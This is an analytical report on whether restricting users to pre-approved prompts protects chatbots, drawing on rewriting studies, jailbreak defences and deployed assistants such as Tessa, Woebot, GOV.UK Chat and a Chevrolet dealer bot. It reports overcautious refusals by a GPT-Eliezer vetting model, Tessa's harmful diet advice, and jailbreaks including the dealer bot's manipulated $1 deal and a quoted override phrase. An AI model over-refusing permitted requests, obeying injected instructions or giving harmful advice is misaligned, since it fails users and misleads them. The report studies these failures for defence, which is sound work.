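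However, preset prompts are usually general, which can make the results less relevant. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), a study in which participants wrote their own prompts, describes a good prompt for its task as one that is specific to the design brief, builds on earlier results and spells out visual features. According to the study, vague prompts such as "give me a building" tend to produce results with little relevance to the task. A developer who doesn't know the brief can't write an approved prompt specific to it, and a system that sends each prompt without the conversation history can't build on earlier results.

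Templates with slots are a compromise. The writing tool in *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) accepts only prompts that follow one of 12 templates, which have gaps for details such as a topic or a claim. A language model checks each prompt and, if it follows none of the templates, returns an error with a hint about the closest one. Users therefore know about the constraint and can work within it, so the tool is better suited to testing the research on constraints than a secret list would be. But the study was about personalised AI, not the effect of the templates.

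No published experiment seems to have compared the originality of work by novices limited to a preset list of prompts with that of work by novices free to choose their own. Even if the novices using the list produced more original work, that wouldn't justify replacing requests, because a developer could show the same prompts as suggestions and still let novices type something else.

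## Experiments on rewritten and restricted requests

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the forum's claim either, although one would be fairly easy to run. The closest evidence comes from systems that rewrite requests. The loss from rewriting probably underestimates the loss from proxy prompts, because a rewriter can keep much of what the user asked for, while a proxy prompt keeps only the choice of an item from a list.

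### What a direct test would need

Researchers would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same assistant. Both would use the same model and settings, but one would accept open input and the other would use proxy prompts. Each participant would first write down what they wanted to make. Judges who didn't know which version had produced a text would rate its novelty without seeing that description, and then read the description and rate how well the text fitted it. A single rating for creativity could count a text as a success even if it wasn't what the participant wanted.

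The researchers would have to finish the list of approved prompts before they saw the participants' ideas. Otherwise they could write a prompt for each idea, and the list might do better than the participants' own wording. They should also try lists of several lengths, because the forum's contributors expected the loss to shrink as the list grew. A third group could see the list and choose from it, which would help show whether any harm comes from the list itself or from the secret replacement.

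The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*² people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 64 people per group, and detecting a small one of 0.2 would take about 400.

Since a model's answers to the same prompt vary, the researchers should also run each request several times. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this variation with the effect of wording. It uses ten versions of a prompt that asks for things to do with a plastic bottle. Some versions add an example or a persona, and others only reorder the information or add spelling mistakes. But all ten ask for the same thing, so the design can't show what happens to someone whose idea is missing from the list of pre-approved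 prompts.

Studies of templates come a little closer. *A Framework for Collaborating a Large Language Model Tool in Brainstorming* (2024) reports that a prompt template raised scores on every measured dimension of creativity when designers brainstormed with ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now very old. *The Prompt Artists* (2023) describes templates for image generators in which an artist fixes most of the wording and leaves gaps for other people to fill. The fixed wording makes a good picture more likely, and the gaps allow a wide range of results. This supports the idea that people can benefit from someone else's wording. However, users can put any text they like in the gaps, so much of the variety comes from free text, which a strict proxy-prompt system can't allow.

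### Hidden rewriting in DALL-E 3

The most informative experiment on rewriting is in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked people to reproduce a target image as closely as possible with an image generator. They ran the experiment online in December 2023 and analysed results from 1,893 participants. Each participant used DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, without knowing which. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of their $4 fee.

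By default, GPT-4 rewrote developers' prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, typically adding detail. Jahani and colleagues left this step on for one group. For another, they tried to turn it off with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. GPT-4 still rewrote some of this group's prompts, so the experiment probably understates any harm from rewriting.

The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target, measured as the cosine similarity of image embeddings. Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than those with DALL-E 2. When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts for DALL-E 3, the advantage was only 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58 per cent of the gain from the newer model (95 per cent confidence interval, 40 to 76 per cent). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant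 details or slightly changed what the participant meant.

The loss was small, although the percentage makes it sound larger. DALL-E 3's whole advantage was about 0.19 standard deviations, so rewriting reduced it by roughly 0.11. But this rewriter worked from the user's prompt and was meant to improve the picture. Software that replaced the prompt with an item from a general list would presumably do worse.

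A second result from the same experiment may matter more for proxy prompts. When the researchers ran prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they saw only about half of the newer model's advantage. The other half came from people adapting to the newer model. They wrote prompts 24 per cent longer on average and were more likely to reuse and refine an earlier prompt. The adapted prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2.

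People adapted by changing a prompt, looking at the new picture and changing the prompt again. Proxy prompts would largely prevent this. Someone who adds "in evening light" to a request changes its embedding a little, but the nearest approved prompt is probably still the same. The next picture will differ only by chance, so the user can't learn which words help. A proxy-prompt system would therefore lose most of the benefit of users getting better at writing prompts.

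The experiment measured only how closely participants could copy an image, so an original picture would have scored badly. Rewriting may be more useful to people who have only a vague idea of what they want. *DEsignBench* (2023), which explores DALL-E 3 for design work, uses the expanded prompts by default and recommends asking ChatGPT for a detailed description. When a designer wants to change just a few words in a controlled way, it suggests telling ChatGPT to "exactly repeat the same prompt". Participants in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues couldn't sensibly choose between expanded and exact prompts, because they didn't know their prompts were being rewritten.

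In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating pictures of people after users posted historically inaccurate ones, such as ethnically diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. Many commentators concluded that the system was secretly adding words about diversity to users' prompts. Google said that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where this made no sense. It isn't clear how much of the problem came from rewriting, but rewriting can easily cause this kind of mistake, because an addition that improves the results for "a doctor" can ruin a request for a particular historical scene.

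### Rewriting only the risky requests

Rewriting sacrifices much less creativity if the software leaves most requests alone. *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) proposes a method for image generators that changes a prompt only when it seems likely to produce an unsafe picture. A language model first estimates the risk. If the risk exceeds the developer's limit, the model suggests rewritten prompts, and the software picks one that is safer and close to the original in meaning. A second model then checks the finished picture. If the picture fails, the software starts again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

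In its ideal form, the method replaces each prompt with the nearest safe one, as measured by the angle between embeddings. This closely resembles a proxy-prompt system, except that the safe prompts are all possible prompts whose risk is below the limit, rather than a list somebody wrote. A safe request is its own nearest safe prompt, so ordinary users lose nothing. However, nobody has vetted all those prompts, and the software has to rely on fallible models to recognise them.

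Lee and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 harmless captions of everyday photographs, and it left 97.7 per cent of them unchanged. Picture quality and the match between picture and caption were almost the same as without any safeguard. On one set of unsafe prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 51 to 4 per cent, according to two automatic detectors. The paper's headline figure, a relative reduction of 16.7 to 60.0 per cent, is smaller because it compares the method with other strong safeguards. Four existing attack techniques raised the share of inappropriate pictures to at most 6 per cent, though an attacker who knew how the method worked might do better.

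Results in the same tests varied greatly with the design. An older rewriting method called POSI left only 25.9 per cent of the harmless captions unchanged, and the pictures generated with it matched the captions noticeably less well. Two filters blocked 13.5 and 32.9 per cent of the captions. This selective rewriter was therefore less restrictive than either filter for harmless requests.

Captions of everyday photographs are an easy test, however. The rewriter's instructions require all characters to be fully clothed, for example, which conflicts with a request for a classical nude. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when the unsafe content is central to a request, the user may get a safer substitute. A stricter risk limit also makes the rewritten prompts differ more from the originals. This mainly hurts people whose legitimate ideas are close to something forbidden, such as the forum's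 hypothetical writer of a limerick about dynamite.

Lee and colleagues also prove that some change in a system's output is unavoidable:

*U* + *A* ≥ *U*₀.

Here *U*₀ is how unsafe the original generator's pictures are on average, *U* is the same figure for the protected system, and *A* is how far the protected system's output departs from the original's, averaged over all prompts. This departure is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any event. An unsafe picture is one such event, so its probability can't fall by more than the total variation. To reduce the share of unsafe pictures from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, *A* has to be at least 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1.

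This minimum is low when few requests are risky. Proxy prompts change the output far more than the minimum because they replace safe requests too. For the user who wanted a poem about a ferryman called Anton, the departure would be close to 1, since an open model would nearly always mention him and the approved prompt would rarely produce a poem that did. But total variation doesn't measure creative loss, since two equally good answers can be far apart. If the user had wanted a poem about any grandparent, a large departure might have done no harm.

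### Defences for text and agents

Evidence on defences for text is less directly relevant, because the usual tests have right answers. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that compresses a request to reveal what the user really wants. A small model keeps or drops each word. The software adds the remaining words to the system prompt as the user's supposed intention, and the main model still receives the full original request. In one example, a jailbreak hides its question in a long story about a detective novel, and the compressor leaves only a request to devise a plan for selling illegal goods online.

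The researchers compared this defence with several others, using attacks from an existing benchmark on three models. They also tested how well an early 2024 version of GPT-4 answered ordinary questions with each defence in place.

| Defence | What the main model works from | Successful jailbreaks, average | GPT-4's average score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The request | 35% | 69.7 |
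| SmoothLLM | Several altered copies of the request | 7% | 58.0 |
| Erase-and-check | The request, unless a check flags one of its variants | 4% | 69.3 |
| SecurityLingua | The request and its supposed intention | 1% | 72.0 |

SmoothLLM was the only one of these defences that made the model answer from altered requests, and it lowered the score by nearly 12 points. Li and colleagues think this is because the altered copies no longer meant quite the same thing. The alterations are random, so a good paraphrase would probably lower the score less, but they didn't test a defence that paraphrases the request. The two defences that kept the user's wording barely lowered the score or slightly raised it. This fits the results for images, where rewriting did the most harm when it altered requests that were already fine.

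The questions covered science, general knowledge and mathematics, so the scores don't show how these defences affect creative work. A real novelist might send almost the same request as the jailbreaker in the example. Because the compressor treats the story as a distraction, it would tell the model that the novelist wants a plan for selling illegal goods. The model still receives the full request and may realise that the story is what matters to the novelist, but the tests didn't measure how often it does.

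The most relevant defence for agents is CaMeL (2025), which is related to the dual LLM pattern. The privileged model plans the work from the user's request. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against the developer's security rules before it runs. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in a standard test for agents while its task performance stays "comparable", which could still mean a small loss.

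CaMeL shows that a developer can isolate untrusted data with a moderate loss of usefulness, but it doesn't measure the loss from isolating a model from its users. The planning model reads the user's request and treats it as trusted, so CaMeL doesn't protect against a user trying to jailbreak that model.

### Safety training as another cause of bland output

The way a developer trains a model can make an assistant boring, and users may wrongly blame restrictions on what they can ask. Several studies have found that models given open input wrote blandly or unconvincingly, so proxy prompts can't have been the cause.

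In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) describe workshops they ran in 2023 with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard and could type whatever they wanted. They gave the tools an average of 54.6 on an index of creativity support, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Most found the jokes bland, like "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". They also complained that safety measures erased minority groups and their perspectives, which they considered censorship.

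The workshops show that open input doesn't guarantee good comedy, but not why the jokes were bland, because the comedians had no version without safety measures to compare with. Safety training may have been responsible, but the models of 2023 may also just have been bad at jokes. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that choosing comedians who already used AI probably biased the results, most likely in the tools' favour.

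*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested role-playing, an ability that safety training might be expected to damage. Models played 800 characters from existing stories, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each prompt described the character and the scene and told the model to act as an expert actor. Other language models then deducted points for inconsistencies with the character. The average score was 3.21 for the paragons, 3.14 for the flawed but good characters, 2.71 for the egoists and 2.62 for the villains.

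In a scene where two scheming rulers were supposed to outwit each other, one model had them insult and threaten each other instead. The prompt contained everything the model needed, so the mistake can't have come from a restriction on the request. Approved prompts would make this worse for a writer with a villain of their own, because the model wouldn't receive the villain's description.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, partly because some models known for it played villains badly. This is plausible, but their main results include no comparison with models without such training. Some of the details also don't fit the explanation well. Among the villains, models lost more points on loyal characters (3.74 on average) than on cruel ones (3.33) or manipulative ones (3.39), and it isn't obvious why safety training would make loyalty difficult to play. Only 23 of the villains were loyal,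 but loyalty was also among the harder traits for paragons. Perhaps complicated characters are harder to play, and villains are often complicated.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) includes the comparison that the other two studies lack. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, give answers that people like and avoid harmful ones. West and Potts gave the same tasks to the base version of Llama 3.1 and to four versions with such further training.

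The further training made the models more predictable. When the researchers asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the version further trained by Meta, the company behind Llama, answered 7 most of the time, while the base model's answers were much more evenly spread. In rock paper scissors against an opponent that knew the model's probabilities, the larger base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate. For Meta's further-trained version, the gap was 50 points.

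West and Potts also had people compare four-line poems by the base model and two of the trained versions. They held contests on four subjects, with five poems per model in each, and people judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant one, and people preferred one of its poems overall only once. Its winning coffee poem was about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while a trained model wrote about a rich aroma filling the air.

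This is a small study of one family of models, and the further training had several purposes, so the results can't show how much of the change came from safety training. People's preference for pleasant answers may explain as much of it as safety training does. But the study shows that a model can become less original without any restriction on what users ask.

It also suggests that proxy prompts may reduce variety more than one would expect if the model could answer the same prompt in many ways. Suppose a trained model writes nearly the same poem whenever it is asked for one about coffee. With open input, users still get different poems because their requests include different details, such as a grandmother's percolator or a cup spilled on a train. Proxy prompts replace all these requests with the same approved prompt, so the users get nearly the same poem. To separate the effect of training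 from the effect of proxy prompts, an experiment would need four groups, with a base model and a trained model each receiving either open input or approved prompts.

Since proxy prompts keep jailbreaks typed by users from reaching the model, a developer could choose a model with less safety training and perhaps get more original writing, making up for some of the loss. However, this model might give more bad replies to the vetted prompts, so the developer would have to retest them all or store replies that had already been checked. Users might not prefer the more original writing either. In West and Potts's contests, the base model's poems had the lowest median rank for overall preference.

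## Assistants built on scripts and approved questions

No working assistant with a published record seems to use proxy prompts in the strict sense. The most similar systems are chatbots that can send only prewritten replies, and services that offer users a menu or limit a model to approved sources. They restrict different things, so each is evidence about a different part of the forum's claim.

| Assistant | What users could enter | What reached a model that writes text |
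|---|---|---|
| Tessa, scripted version (eating disorders) | Anything | Nothing |
| Tessa with generated answers, from 2022 | Anything | At least some of the users' questions |
| Woebot (therapy exercises) | Answers to its questions, partly in free text | Nothing, except in a trial |
| Therabot (therapy) | Anything | What the user typed |
| Character.AI's Stories (fiction) | Characters, a genre, a premise and turns of the plot | Those choices |
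| A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot | Anything | What the user typed, apparently |
| GOV.UK Chat (government services) | Questions without obvious personal data | The question and passages of official guidance |

### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot for women at risk of developing an eating disorder. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere wrote the programme, and the company X2AI (later Cass) ran the software. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes an introduction and eight short conversations by text message or Facebook Messenger, in which users could type whatever they liked in answer to Tessa's questions. The software sent prewritten replies, sometimes after classifying a comment as positive, negative or unclear. Certain keywords triggered ready-made modules, including one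 for crises.

This is stricter than proxy prompts, because no model wrote any of the replies. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, which reviews similar chatbots, describes the programme as effective at reducing weight and shape concerns among at-risk American women.

Chan and colleagues reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found that the script's most common problem was comments nobody had expected. When Tessa asked for a few things that made users feel good about themselves, one replied that they hated their appearance and had no friends. The prewritten answer was "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user gave "Don't eat" as a goal for healthy eating, and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back. These are real examples of the same failure as the invented cooking assistant that answers a person in crisis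 with a recipe.

The opposite mistake also happened when a user wrote that they were only hurting themselves with negative talk about their body, and the words "hurting myself" set off the crisis module. Tessa asked about suicidal thoughts, and the exchange kept repeating until the user wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good.

The team fixed many of these failures by replacing most of the script's praise with neutral sentences that suit almost any comment. The reply to "Don't eat" became a thank-you for thinking about the question. This no longer rewards the user for not eating, but Chan and colleagues admit that it doesn't address the problem either. It is the forum's "100% boring" in practice, because a reply that has to suit every comment can't respond to any particular one.

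The team spent at most 60 hours over six months reading the transcripts, which is not much. After 10 March 2020 they found only minor errors in 26,305 lines of comments, though they didn't measure whether users noticed the improvement.

In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had funded Tessa and offered it to the public, says nobody told it about the change. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says the change was part of the contract. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives both accounts and describes what happened the following spring, when NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa.

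Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It offered resources on "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice, according to Gizmodo. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May 2023, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

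Tessa's script was safe and its generated answers did harm, but this supports the forum's claim less than it seems to, because Maxwell didn't jailbreak anything. NEDA blamed "bad actors" who had tricked the chatbot, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, but Maxwell had asked Tessa a very ordinary question. Proxy prompts might well have failed in the same way. The software could have matched her question to an approved prompt such as "Suggest some healthy eating habits", and the model could have replied with the same diet tips. To prevent that, someone who knows about eating disorders would have had to read the replies as well as the prompt.

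Tessa's scripted replies were also a problem. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, sent in screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws says that this was prewritten text. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denies that her team wrote it. If both are right, someone outside her team added it to the script, which would mean that a vetted list protects users only while the people who vet it also control it.

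*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included an algorithm for giving more nuanced replies, and cites the "great qualities" answer as evidence. This seems backwards, because that answer was a standard scripted line, and the algorithm, which distinguished negative comments from positive ones, was part of the remedy.

The comparison is also limited because nobody has published how many people received diet advice from the later version. The audience had probably changed too, since the researchers designed the programme for people at risk of an eating disorder, while NEDA was now promoting it to people who already had one.

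### Woebot and Therabot

Woebot, launched in 2017, was a scripted chatbot that guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* reported an early trial in which two weeks of using Woebot reduced college students' depression more than reading informational material did. Woebot was also expected to reduce anxiety more, but it didn't.

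Woebot's maker later ran the most direct comparison of scripted and generated text. In October 2023, 160 adults each used one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks, and neither they nor the statistician knew who had which (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

In the generative version, a classifier first looked for signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the software withheld the message from the language model and offered the user helplines. A second check steered users back to the subject if they typed gibberish or commands such as "forget your previous instructions". Messages that passed both checks went to the model, along with rules against diagnosing or giving medical advice, and software checked the reply before the user saw it.

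The two versions differed most in how well they identified users' problems. Both asked users what was wrong, described the problem back to them and asked whether the description was right. Users confirmed it in 98 per cent of cases with the generative version and 69 per cent with the scripted one. The scripted version had to sort each problem into a prepared category, so most of its errors were probably false matches. The rate of false matches was up to 31 per cent, even though the app was mainly for talking about problems.

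Surprisingly, users don't seem to have minded the script. Average satisfaction was 23.5 with the generative version and 24 with the scripted one, and the two groups felt about equally attached to Woebot. Only 34 per cent of people with the scripted version could tell which one they had, so it can't have been obviously mechanical. However, the trial was small. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a trial with groups of about 80 can reliably detect only differences of 0.45 standard deviations or more. People might also take longer than the trial's two weeks to get tired of a script.

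The study team, who worked for the company, also read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. Four were undesirable, including one that told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". If the replies were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.14 per cent. This estimate comes from volunteers who mostly wanted the app to work, so it is little evidence of how the app would handle determined attackers.

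Woebot Health closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). She also thought AI was moving faster than the US Food and Drug Administration could regulate it (STAT, 2025, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*). Neither reason involves users getting bored, so the closure is not evidence that pre-approved prompts reduce creativity. It does show that even a tightly controlled script may be expensive to get approved.

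Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, writes its own replies to whatever users type. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab leads the project, also co-wrote the Tessa paper, in which he and his colleagues suggested an AI-driven chatbot as the next step if the script worked. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot or to wait. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent, their anxiety by 31 per cent and their concerns related to eating disorders by 19 per cent.

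Some people would have improved without Therabot, so these percentages need to be compared with the waiting group's. That group had no chatbot at all, so even the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of generated text. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists three reasons the researchers suggest for Therabot's success: its basis in proven therapies, its availability at any hour, and its natural, personalised dialogue. Scripted chatbots also have the first two. Only a trial of Therabot against a good script could show how much the dialogue adds to people's recovery. In Woebot's trial, the closest to such a test, the generative version understood people better but didn't satisfy them more.

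To keep Therabot safe, a person monitored every interaction and stepped in if a reply was harmful or not based on evidence, the Associated Press reported. The developers of a script read each reply once, before anyone uses it, but Therabot's supervisors had to keep reading for as long as people used the system. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warned that such systems can become dangerous to users in a crisis without oversight by clinicians.

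Letting users press buttons is a simpler way to avoid misunderstandings, because the software doesn't have to guess what they mean. Scripted chatbots such as JEM, which teaches people about body image and eating disorders, largely work this way. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction among people who used it in ordinary life and answered a survey, though those who had given up on it were presumably less likely to answer.

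### Character.AI's guided stories

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots with a personality, such as a video-game hero. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with these characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and lower the limit as the date approached. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the company promised them other "ways to be creative", such as making videos and stories.

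Character.AI's ban was a response to concerns about harm to children, not to jailbreaking. Several families had sued the company over such harm, and lawmakers were pressing it as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). In the best-known case, a 14-year-old boy in Florida had fallen in love with a chatbot before he killed himself. The danger came from the long, intimate conversations the product was made for, so a perfect defence against jailbreaks would have done little to reduce it.

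Character.AI's main replacement for teen chat is a format called Stories. Particle.news' *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided ‘Stories’ Experience* explains that users pick two or three characters and a genre, set a premise, and then choose between branches of a plot illustrated with generated pictures. In the terms used for proxy prompts, Stories is a template with slots, but it gives no comparable guarantee because other users created most of the characters. Unless the company vets every character, text by strangers can still shape what the model writes. If users word the premise themselves, that is also a free-text slot.

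With Stories, teenagers can no longer write their own lines and have the character answer them. They can still decide much of the plot, and a model that fills in the rest might produce a better story than they would have, but they can't say anything that isn't among the branches. Roth (2025) notes in *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats* that Stories is available to everyone. Character.AI still let adults keep their open-ended chats, so it evidently doesn't think one can replace the other.

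Some of the users affected welcomed the change. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* describes the reactions overall as mixed and quotes two users from the company's Reddit forum. One, a self-identified teenager, was angry about the ban but also happy, because "my addiction might be over finally". The other found it disappointing but right. People who post on a forum about a chatbot aren't typical users, but the comments show that some people want less of an open-ended system even when they enjoy it.

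Others worried about how the company would carry out the ban. A bioethics professor at Berkeley warned that teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, and asked California to issue a public announcement, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would check ages. The company had announced a new system for checking them, but Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, tells parents that users only enter a date of birth, which they can easily make up. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 can therefore avoid the restricted version, however well it works.

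The company doesn't seem to have published figures on whether teenagers are better off, or on what they make with Stories.

### A car dealer's chatbot

Companies that put a chatbot on their website usually have a more modest worry, that somebody will make it say something stupid and post the result. This happened in December 2023 to Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer whose chatbot ran on ChatGPT and came from a start-up called Fullpath. Visitors could type anything, and screenshots showed the chatbot writing Python code for the equations of fluid flow and recommending a Ford.

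In the most famous exchange, a user instructed the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer (quoted in CATA's *Chevrolet Dealer’s Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1*, 2023). The user then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. Futurism points out that the offer wasn't binding. Fullpath took the chatbot off the dealer's site.

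Proxy prompts would have prevented this, and the user would have got the price list or the opening hours. The forum's contributor recommended the method for simple business interfaces like this one, where few customers need help with unrelated subjects such as fluid dynamics.

Fullpath chose a milder remedy. About a day after the screenshots spread, The Autopian found that Fullpath's chatbots refused every question that had nothing to do with cars. Even questions vaguely connected to cars "failed to get an interesting response". Customers could apparently still ask about cars in their own words, so Fullpath kept most of the chatbots' usefulness but had no guarantee that they couldn't be tricked. The Autopian reported more than 3,000 attempts to trick them that weekend, and Fullpath's chief executive said that most had failed. But even a very low success rate is a problem, because one screenshot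 is enough for a news story.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services, from benefits to visas. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, has good reason to avoid a failure like that of the car dealer's chatbot that a user tricked into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Unlike most developers, the agency publishes both the chatbot's design and its results.

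Users of GOV.UK Chat ask questions in their own words. According to DSIT's official record, *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), software rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then works out what the user wants and picks one of several predefined kinds of response, somewhat like the action-selector pattern. There are separate kinds for greetings and requests for personal advice, for example. If official guidance can answer the question, the software searches about 100,000 pages for the most relevant passages, and the model writes an answer from them. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) also describes one safeguard that can block a question before the model answers it and another that checks the finished answer.

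The developers have therefore set the sources and the kinds of response in advance, but not the questions. They left the questions open because the service covers so much guidance that they require every improvement to work across all topics, and a list of approved prompts would only cover specific queries.

Because the user's words reach the model, jailbreaks remain possible. In Government Digital Service (2024), the developers admitted that they had encountered jailbreaks in their own tests, and according to the official record, nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail. In two public pilots, people asked about 26,500 questions and made 508 jailbreak attempts. According to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the safeguards stopped them all. However, the developers could count only the attempts they noticed, so they may have missed a successful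 jailbreak that looked like an ordinary conversation.

The same report gives an idea of how much the restrictions limit GOV.UK Chat, which answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope and is accurate in 90 per cent of its answers. If the accuracy figure applies to the questions it answers, about 79 per cent of in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer, 9 per cent get a flawed one and 12 per cent get none. Many of the flawed answers are only incomplete. Some questions used to go unanswered because of how people phrased them, so the developers let the system ask what the user meant. Someone who gets no answer from a proxy-prompt system has to guess which other wording might match.

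In a survey of app users with only 45 responses, 73 per cent (probably 33 people) found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64 per cent (probably 29) were satisfied with it. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, and people liked the service better when it was faster. Showing the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest would help, but the developers would first have to redesign the safeguards that check complete answers. A proxy-prompt system with stored replies could respond almost at once.

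GOV.UK Chat became available in the government's app in March 2026 and launched officially in mid-May. Complaints followed about its answers to legitimate questions. Dan Neidle, a tax expert, asked whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his right to tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the chatbot told him that the scheme had no upper income limit, although parents lose the benefit above £100,000. The safeguards let this through because nothing about it looked unsafe. If the chatbot had used an approved prompt about the income limit, an expert could have caught the mistake before the launch, and the question is common enough to have justified the extra work.

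## General assistants that accept any request

ChatGPT, Claude and other general assistants can't be limited to approved sources, as GOV.UK Chat is, and no list of approved prompts would cover everything people ask them. Their developers let users type anything but restrict other things, such as which model answers a risky request and who can use the strongest version.

### A second model that vets each prompt

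In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out, Stuart_Armstrong and rgorman (2022), in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, proposed having a second language model read every prompt before ChatGPT did. They told this model to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI, and warned it that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. The model had to say yes or no to sending each prompt to ChatGPT, then explain why. If it said yes, the software would send the prompt unchanged; otherwise, the user would get an error message.

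They reported that this "eliminates jailbreaking" in their tests. Commenters soon got dangerous prompts past it, often with text that the vetting model treated as part of its own instructions. Marking the user's prompt more clearly stopped some but not all of these attacks.

The commenters also found that the vetting model rejected harmless prompts. It rejected all four that one commenter tried, including requests for the story of Beowulf as the theme song of *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* and for a story about Cookie Monster in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers. The stated reason for rejecting the Beowulf prompt was that the retelling might lead to something offensive. Another commenter asked for a metaphor for a polite message about an opportunity they were inclined to take, and the model answered that hackers could use the metaphor to make a dangerous action look harmless. In these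 cases an ordinary filter blocked the kind of requests that the forum's contributors expected to lose with proxy prompts.

One reply was that the real Yudkowsky would tell people not to send a superintelligent AI any messages at all, so the model was playing its part correctly. Much of the excess caution seems to have come from the instructions. When a commenter replaced Yudkowsky with an unnamed AI researcher and asked for only a yes or no, the model still rejected the malicious prompts they tried but accepted the harmless ones, including a request for a poem about a daffodil. This was an informal test with a handful of prompts.

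Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT already seemed to send prompts to a separate moderation model, so OpenAI could have made that filter just as strict by changing its threshold. Developers therefore already had the idea of a vetting model, but they lacked a way to make it stricter with attackers without making it stricter with other users.

### Classifiers

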